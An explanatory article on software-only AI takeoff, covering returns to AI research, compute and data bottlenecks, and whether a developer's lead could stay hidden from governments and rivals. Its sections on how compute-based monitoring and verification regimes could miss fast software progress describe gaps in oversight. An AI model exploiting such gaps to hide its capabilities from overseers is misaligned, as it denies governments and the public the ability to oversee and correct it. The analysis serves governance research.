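# Software-only AI takeoff and whether a large AI lead could stay hidden

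## What a hidden AI lead would be

A hidden AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence whose size rivals or governments do not know, even if they know that the project behind it exists. A developer can get ahead by buying more chips and building more data centers, which costs billions of dollars and happens largely in plain view. It can also find better methods for using the chips it already has, which may leave little trace outside the company. AI systems now do part of the research that produces such methods. If they came to do all of it, one developer's progress might speed up a great deal without any new construction, and a government that estimated its lead by counting chips could be badly wrong.

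### Frontier models and the compute behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given moment. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight, while others keep it private and sell access to the model over the internet.

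Training sets a model's weights. It starts with pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. At the time of the report, the computing alone for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion.

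This computing power is usually called compute, and training is only one use of it. Another is inference, which means running a finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. Inference takes more compute when the model works through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers also use compute for experiments to find out which research ideas work. Research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, as Bengio and colleagues note, so most of the compute a large developer pays for never serves a customer.

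### Two sources of progress

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attributes AI progress to either more compute or better software. More compute can come from a bigger budget or better chips. OpenAI's GPT-3 was roughly a scaled-up GPT-2, and the extra scale took the model from mostly incoherent text to conversation and working code. Software covers nearly everything else: the design of the network, the training procedure, the techniques for getting good data, and the programs around a model that let it use tools or work as an agent. Improvement in software is called algorithmic progress.

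*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares two ways to measure software progress: how much less compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of capability, and how much more capable the models trained with a fixed amount of compute are each year. Most published estimates use the first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year, Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold, and Forethought, a research organisation, estimates a doubling about every six months, or fourfold a year. The estimates vary widely because capability is hard to measure. Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, so both software and compute have been substantial sources of progress.

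This matters for secrecy because a developer can gain a lead through better methods without adding chips. If the threefold figure holds, and a model needs 90,000 chips for three months today, an equally good model would need 30,000 chips for the same three months a year later, and 10,000 the year after that. A developer with 90,000 chips whose methods are a year ahead of everyone else's could therefore train a model for which a competitor would need 270,000. A competitor with the same number of chips would have to buy, house and find power for another 180,000 to match it.

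The two sources are less separate than the arithmetic suggests, though. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) indicate that the gains from better methods depend heavily on how much compute a developer applies them to. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the older LSTM network design to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, made up 72% of the measured efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale). For very small training runs, all the algorithmic gains together might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of ordinary hardware improvement would bring.

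That work covers pre-training but not the newer gains from post-training, so it shouldn't carry too much weight. But if the pattern holds, an unknown group with a few racks of chips couldn't make much progress through clever ideas alone. The developers best placed to build a large software lead would be the well-known ones that already run enormous numbers of chips. The same findings suggest that algorithmic progress comes in occasional large jumps separated by long periods of refinement. A lead could therefore open quite suddenly if one developer had the next big idea and kept it secret.

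### A takeoff without new chips

A software-only takeoff is a period in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, with no need for new chips. Forethought calls it a software intelligence explosion. It would begin once a developer had AI systems that could do all of AI research, from proposing ideas and designing experiments to building the next system. The developer would run very many copies of them on its existing chips. The copies would find better methods, which the developer would use to build more capable or cheaper AI systems to do the research, and those would look for further improvements. Progress would speed up if each round of improvement outweighed the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and would otherwise slow down.

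Forethought assumes constant hardware to isolate what software alone could do. Real developers would presumably keep buying chips, so a real takeoff might draw on both software and hardware.

A lead that rests on new data centers looks very different from outside. OpenAI and Meta announced plans to spend $500 billion and $65 billion on computing infrastructure, sums that Bengio and colleagues cite as signs of how far the industry is betting on scale. Any competitor could read about those plans long before the money had turned into working chips. For software, the same report offers the example of two OpenAI models: GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI likely used less compute to train it. An observer who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. (GPT-5 is a case of ordinary software progress and not of a takeoff, but the problem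 for the observer is the same.)

### Fewer signs, and less time to read them

People who worry about a hidden software lead often conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a software lead would leave fewer signs than a hardware lead. The second is that it could grow faster than outsiders can find out about it.

A software-driven lead may leave fewer signs because better algorithms shrink the hardware that a given capability requires, so anyone who monitors hardware has to watch more and more of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that, for arms-control-style agreements, the pool of monitored compute must either start large or expand over time. In the example above, inspectors who looked only at sites with 90,000 chips or more would have caught the first training run and missed an equally capable one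 a year later. Forethought goes further and expects rapid software progress to make compute-based measures obsolete for the leading developers. Governments would then have to follow research inside the companies and test their strongest internal systems.

A software-only takeoff would leave fewer signs, but far from none. Automated researchers run on chips, and chips can't serve customers while they do research. The company also has employees, investors and very likely a few spies. How much each kind of sign would reveal is an empirical question that has to be answered separately.

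Delay is a separate problem, because even accurate information can arrive too late. Suppose outsiders always learn the truth about a developer's internal models three months late. For simplicity, suppose also that all progress comes from algorithms and that rivals move at the ordinary pace. If the developer moves at that pace too, the delay does little harm, because its lead stays the same. But if AI researchers make the developer's progress five times faster (a progress multiplier of 5), it makes fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress in three months while its rivals make three, so its lead is a year longer than the latest information suggests. With a multiplier of 10, the error is 27 months. The error grows even though the outsiders' sources are just as good, because the developer makes more progress during the same delay.

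A takeoff could produce many signs and still move too fast for others to respond, if the signs took three months to collect, interpret and believe. A lead that produced very few signs could also grow so slowly that leaks and departing employees revealed it while there was plenty of time to respond. The troubling case needs both few signs and high speed, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

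### Hidden from whom, and what exactly

Secrecy also comes in degrees, and the word "hidden" covers several situations that call for different responses.

The public is the easiest group to hide a lead from. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how the models behind well-known chatbots spend months in internal use before release. Much of that delay is for safety testing, which few people would want to shorten. Competitors are similarly uninformed, but a developer has a strong motive to keep them that way, because selling a model that can speed up AI research gives everyone else the same speed-up. *The Hidden AI Frontier* predicts that this motive will strengthen as models improve, and that some important systems may eventually never be released.

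The US government often knows no more about an American developer's models than other outsiders do, according to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, a policy paper that argues for closing the gap. The voluntary testing framework that the government created in June 2026 applies to models that companies plan to release, so it can miss a model that stays inside the company. The institute points out that thousands of employees may know about a new capability before any official does. A rival state with a source among those employees, or with a stolen copy of the weights, could therefore know more about an American model than the US government does. A developer can hide a lead from one party without hiding it from the others, and they may find out in any order.

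An AI project's existence is the hardest thing to conceal, at least at the scale of today's frontier. The capability of its models is much easier to conceal, since outsiders can't test models they can't use. The rate of improvement is the easiest to conceal. A single demonstration can reveal roughly what a model can do, but to judge its developer's pace, an observer needs at least two reliably dated measurements, and preferably some idea of how much of the research AI systems did. The rate matters most for a software-only takeoff, since two companies with equally good models today may have very different models in a year.

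Partial disclosure is common. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the world learned that the model existed and was extraordinarily good at mathematics, but very little about its other abilities or how soon its successor would follow.

A company can therefore be famous while its lead stays hidden. Anthropic was already one of the best-known AI developers in March 2026 when a data leak revealed its model Mythos, which, as Fortune (2026) reported, the company's own draft announcement described as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is a more extreme case. Its name and its purpose are public, but it has never released a model, and America First Policy Institute concludes that the US government has no visibility into it. (That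 may be too strong, since a company can brief officials in private. But the public record offers no way to tell.)

### The field in December 2026

The strongest public models come from US companies. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on November 17 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on December 3 the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months. The size of the gap depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October to rely more on private questions, the open-weight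 deficit grew from 3 points to 12. These figures compare only models that outsiders can use. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the more than two dozen sources for Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Raschka also cautions that the labs may have reached the score used for the 93-day estimate earlier in private. The leading US developers could therefore be well over three or four months ahead of their Chinese rivals, or somewhat less if the Chinese labs are holding back strong models too. Even the leading developer can't be sure how long its lead is, because it has to guess at other developers' unreleased models.

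## How AI research by AI could raise capability without new chips

A lead of a few months could grow on the same chips if AI systems took over the research that produced it. In a software-only takeoff, each improvement the systems find gets more research out of those chips. If a model takes less computing to run, more copies of it can run at once. A better training procedure produces a more capable model from the same amount of computing, so each copy is a better researcher. Each round of research therefore starts with more or better AI researchers than the last.

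This loop can run quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

AI systems already do some AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own count, in which the share of its research and development work that its AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. People still do the rest of the work and catch what the models miss. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

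*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that fully automating AI research would not guarantee runaway progress, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion.

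### How many researchers the chips could run

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's March 2025 analysis for Forethought starts from full automation, which they define as AI systems that can do every task in AI research and development and could replace any remote research worker at a company that advances the state of the art. A model that writes nearly all of a company's code but needs people to choose the experiments doesn't qualify.

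AI systems that can do AI research would be numerous from the start, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A developer that has just trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies in early 2025, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. At the time, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide worked on AI software of any kind, most of them far from the frontier.

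Chan and colleagues give a more explicit estimate, though it isn't an independent check, because Eth and Davidson are among the paper's 22 authors. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day for a person. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by about a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Running that many would use all of OpenAI's inference compute and leave none for customers, but even a tenth of that compute would be equivalent to at least 200,000 researchers.

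These estimates assume that a model as good as an expert costs about as much to run as today's models, which may well be false at first. Models often do better when they think for longer, and the first system might match human researchers only by thinking for a very long time. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which it needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, and frontier companies already employ thousands of researchers.

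The automated workforce would grow from there, because each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies. Even at today's rate of improvement, Chan and colleagues expect it to grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a later Forethought paper, describes a case in which the workforce grows from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, to 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. The paper presents these specific numbers with little confidence. Still, a thousandfold increase in headcount on the same chips takes only about ten doublings of efficiency.

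Full automation would therefore affect the speed of progress in two ways. First, the pace would jump as a very large workforce started work at roughly the same time. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they guess it would then double every month or two. Second, the feedback loop of AI improving AI might or might not accelerate progress further after that, but the jump doesn't depend on it doing so.

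### When the loop speeds up

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second. Progress slows because the workforce doubles each time but the work triples. If those doublings instead take three papers and 4.5 papers, they need 1.5 months and then a little over one month, and progress speeds up.

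To go from this example to a general rule, we need one number, the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let A be software efficiency and R all the research effort so far, both set to 1 at the start. Then

A = R^r

On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, so research effort per month is proportional to A. To double A, the researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But the workforce is now twice as large, so the time needed changes by a factor of

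2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the factor is 1 and every doubling takes the same amount of time. The table shows the results for other values of r if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 months | 10 months | 53 months |
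| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.3 days | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

With r at 0.7, each doubling requires 2.7 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before. Progress slows but never quite stops. With r at 1.2, the research needed grows 1.8-fold per doubling, and with r at 2 it grows 1.4-fold. In both cases the workforce grows faster than the research needed, so each doubling is shorter than the last.

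Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast for a while. Five doublings in ten months is a 32-fold gain, which Eth and Davidson think is perhaps similar to the yearly improvement of frontier AI today from software, hardware and spending together. This would happen when AI systems could already do all of AI research. Even if r were well below 1, a developer could build a large lead over rivals who hadn't automated their research, so showing that r is below 1 would not rule out a hidden lead.

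For values above 1, the formula eventually gives absurd results. At r = 2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into three and a half months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He also shows that if every turn of the loop takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity. Because r must eventually drop below 1 near the physical limits of what a given set of chips can do, the useful question is how far the acceleration gets before then. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for those limits to lie just above the level of the first automated researchers, since humans are presumably the first species clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible one. That seems to me a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but it is little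 help in estimating how much.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody can measure r for automated research before such research exists, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research, assuming that ideas get harder to find at the same rate whether humans or AIs look for them. They compare how fast efficiency in a field improved with how fast research effort in that field grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
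|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI produced the first five figures and presented its methods in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The sixth figure, 4, is much rougher. It is the median algorithm family's 28% annual improvement divided by the roughly 7% annual growth in the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the six to frontier AI.

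They then make two large adjustments. The first raises the estimate, because the computer vision figure covers only training efficiency. Post-training and similar improvements might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so might gains in what models can do, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. The second lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because all of this progress took place while researchers were getting more computing power. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes 0.71 times as long. Neither adjustment comes from a measurement, and together they affect the estimate more than the data do.

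Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers to measure research effort and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields extended well below 1.

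Papers are a poor measure of what happens inside a company, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. On their figures, research inputs grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year and software efficiency at 1.1. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 0.96. In a similar calculation in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which gives an r of 1.

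Estimates of r from papers are above 1, while those from company inputs are about 1. The company estimates may be too low because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the estimated growth of inputs and so raise the estimate of r.

### How fast software is improving

These estimates all depend on the pace of algorithmic progress, and recent figures for that pace differ by a factor of about three. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a rate of about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of about ninefold a year for frontier models, with a range from 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80%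 interval from 2 to 50. Because r is a ratio of two growth rates, raising the assumed annual progress from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles r, if nothing else changes.

But Ho questions what the tenfold figure measures. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient, yet their algorithms don't look that different. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. If growing compute produced gains that earlier studies attributed to researchers, those studies overstate r for a developer with fixed chips. This may be less of a problem for gains from better data, since AI systems could perhaps produce the data themselves. Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion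 is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

The agreement between these sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a handful of people have produced most of the public estimates from overlapping data. Ho is an author of three of the sources, and Parker Whitfill is an author of three, including the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

### What r leaves out

The simplest model includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, because the AI systems become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since a developer could put some of the effort into intelligence instead. Even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. If so, a count of researchers understates the contribution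 of more intelligent systems. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so r might be lower if it were measured for intelligence.

The published values of r for AI are also based on the efficiency of training a model, but the number of AI researchers that can run on the chips depends on the efficiency of running one. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns to the two are.

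The formula A = R^r also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. Chan and colleagues drop this assumption and use two numbers: λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The value of r is λ divided by β. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, compared with 82% under the simpler formula for the same r. Starting from today's pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

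However, a λ of 1.40 is strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. For this reason, the standard model Ord describes has λ at 1 or below. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The odd value may simply arise because λ and β are hard to estimate separately from the data.

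Research also needs compute for experiments and time for training runs, which the basic model leaves out. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if extra researchers had to share a fixed stock of experimental compute, all their estimates of r would fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

Finally, the model comes from economics, where inputs and outputs grow by a few percent a year. In a takeoff, the number of researchers might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, which is clearly wrong because some experiments have to finish before others can begin. Nobody knows how extreme a case must be before the model becomes unreliable.

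### Why a small error around 1 matters

The range of 0.5 to 2 that Eth and Davidson give for r on fixed hardware includes values at which progress slows down and values at which it speeds up. At an r of 0.9, each doubling takes 8% longer than the last, while at 1.1 it takes 6% less time. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes about 14 months at 0.9 and 8 months at 1.1. A millionfold gain takes about 46 months at 0.9 and 12 months at 1.1.

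The early doublings would look almost the same, though. The second doubling would take 33 days at an r of 0.9 and 29 days at 1.1. Measurements of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to tell these apart, so even the developer might not know for some months whether its loop was speeding up or slowing down. Outsiders who learned of each improvement late would need even longer.

The same sensitivity affects the best attempt so far to determine whether today's partly automated loop already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop would sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

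The paper estimates the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold boost from Claude in 2026. Spread over the 16 points gained in between, this comes to about 9% per point. The fourfold boost is very likely an overestimate, so the loop appears to fall short of the threshold. The paper also suggests that the figure has been rising.

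But the 15% threshold depends on the assumption that software efficiency triples every year. If it grows tenfold, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% is enough. Published estimates of this one input therefore differ enough to reverse the answer. This doesn't show that the loop is already self-sustaining, because the survey figure is probably too high and research inputs may have grown faster as well. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

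The better data are mostly inside the companies. To estimate r properly, a researcher would need to know how a developer divides its research budget among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast its algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to running AI researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not report the share itself. A developer could therefore judge much better than any government whether its own progress was about to accelerate.

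## Whether experiments, training time and data hold the loop back

A software-only takeoff would multiply a developer's researchers but not its chips. Researchers usually have to test a new idea by training a model with it. If the idea works, the developer still has to train its next large model, and all of this training needs data. If experiments, large training runs or data fell far behind, millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting, and even a high r (the returns to software research) would do little to speed up progress.

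### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a software-only takeoff. Its strength depends on how far research labor can replace compute.

Suppose a lab's staff design 100 experiments a month and its chips can run exactly 100. If labor can't replace compute at all, a hundred times as many researchers will get nothing more done, because the chips still run 100 experiments. If labor replaces compute easily, the extra researchers can think harder about each design and drop the ideas that would have failed. They might learn as much from 100 well-chosen runs as the old staff would from several thousand.

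Economists call this property the elasticity of substitution and write it as σ (sigma). A common formula for it, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

research effort = (½ × compute^s + ½ × labor^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, research effort is the square root of compute times labor. The table shows how much research effort grows if labor increases and compute stays the same.

| σ | With 100 times the labor | With 10,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
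|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | about 3,200 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | none |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 11 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Labor and compute are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1, and extra researchers then always help a good deal. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort hits a ceiling however many researchers the developer adds. That ceiling can still be high. At σ = 0.8, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could increase its research effort up to 16 times, which would be a very large advantage over a rival with ordinary staff.

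These ceilings depend on the equal weights. Compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at the leading companies, and if it gets two-thirds of the weight, the ceilings fall to about 5 at σ = 0.8 and 1.5 at σ = 0.5. But spending shares are a good guide to the weights only if labs have about the right balance of people and chips today. A huge data center with one slow programmer would gain a great deal from more staff, even if σ were low. If chips have grown so much faster than staff that labs are now short of good researchers, the true ceiling is higher.

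### One dataset, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their model, if σ is above 1, a takeoff needs only that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, explosive growth requires each improvement to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. Under that condition, a fixed team of humans could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

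They looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed with prices between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, so labor and compute looked like strong substitutes. Their second was −0.10, and although a negative value makes no economic sense, this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

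The estimates differ because they measure compute in different units. The first uses raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on it even as its relative price fell, so they were probably using it in place of researchers. The second uses the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, probably because they couldn't replace it with researchers' work.

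It isn't obvious which unit is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version, but if raw compute were the right measure, controlling for the size of frontier training runs shouldn't have changed the result, and it changed it completely. For the second version, they lacked yearly figures and made a very rough assumption that research compute was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption forces the number of near-frontier experiments to stay constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Neither estimate deserves much weight, but the contrast shows that the disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. Fixed compute is a mild constraint if researchers can test ideas on small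 models, but a severe one if they have to test them near full size.

### Whether small experiments are enough

People who find a takeoff plausible, including Davidson, reply that AI systems doing research could get much more out of the same compute. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* mostly expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but they also thought abundant AI labor could get significantly more from it by designing better experiments and making better choices about what to work on. AI labor could also focus on improvements that need no large experiments, such as better scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools). The interviewees thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

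If results from a model one-thousandth the size carry over reliably to the full-sized one, researchers can run 1,000 tests with the compute for one frontier run. Human researchers already rely on this to some extent, so it doesn't remove the compute limit by itself. In Whitfill and Wu's setup, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small tests doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. The limit would loosen only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating.

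Some evidence suggests that results from small experiments are hard to extrapolate to larger ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a team that had tested it only on very small models might have seen a modest improvement and dropped the idea. Tests on small models may therefore be least reliable for the most important ideas.

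Past progress, however, counts against the strictest form of the objection. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant for a decade and extra researchers were useless without more experiments, then effective research effort also stayed constant, and algorithmic progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Published estimates show no clear slowdown, so either researchers can make progress without more near-frontier experiments, or much of what looks like algorithmic progress was a side effect of growing compute.

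### The case for running experiments

Ho and Whitfill argued in their 2025 essay for Epoch AI that statistics on past spending can't settle this question and that researchers should run experiments instead. They proposed randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to see how much each group innovates, and testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They also proposed a controlled test of how much software progress comes from better data. They were fairly modest about what these experiments would achieve, because a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

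*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is close to the second proposal. Nobody appears to have published a test with randomly assigned compute budgets. Newer theory hasn't filled the gap either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model from October 2026, explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in experimental and training compute.

The companies instead publish observations of their own staff, which are hard to interpret. This August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since at least January 2025. But as The Rundown AI points out, the company's researchers also had more compute, so the figure can't be used to separate the effect of AI agents from that of new chips. Allocating budgets randomly would avoid this problem.

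### Months of training

A new frontier model takes weeks or months to train, so a better algorithm found today may not produce a better AI researcher for months. Training also occupies chips that could have run experiments or AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat training compute as a separate possible bottleneck for this reason.

The delay can shrink, because better algorithms also shorten training. Suppose a developer starts with a 90-day run and, each time efficiency doubles, uses half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to shorten the run and half to make the model better. After six doublings, the run takes about 11 days on the same chips, and the resulting model is as good as one trained with the old methods on eight times the compute of the original run. Many improvements don't need a new base model. A developer can extend post-training, write better scaffolding or make the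 model cheaper to run, and deploy the result within days. One base model can presumably be improved only so far, but nobody has published a good estimate of that limit.

Progress could be quick even if training time were fixed. Forethought estimates that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year. If each generation took three months and brought the same gain, the developer would make four years' worth of progress every year at today's pace. A minimum training time rules out doublings that take hours, but it does much less to prevent a lead of several years.

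### Data and feedback

Frontier developers have already trained on much of the useful text on the public internet, and a takeoff wouldn't make people write any faster. If better models need more human data, a shortage could stall the loop.

The usual reply is that AI systems can make their own data. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times, a computer can run each program, and the developer can train the next model on the attempts that worked. But this depends on a reliable way to check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, this kind of training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Its example is choosing a new research direction, one of the main things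 an automated AI researcher would have to do well.

The only reliable way to check many research ideas is to train a model and see whether it improves. The shortage of data is therefore partly a shortage of compute for experiments. But a developer can also learn from records of its own past research, including the failures, which outsiders don't have. A large developer has records of many thousands of experiments, and its AI agents add more every day.

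### How much AI research AI can do

All three limits apply mainly to a developer that has already automated its research. It is easier, though still difficult, to measure how close any developer is to doing that.

METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled contractors, who have about five years' relevant experience on average. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, because the best models were too good for them.

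*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with harder tasks. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

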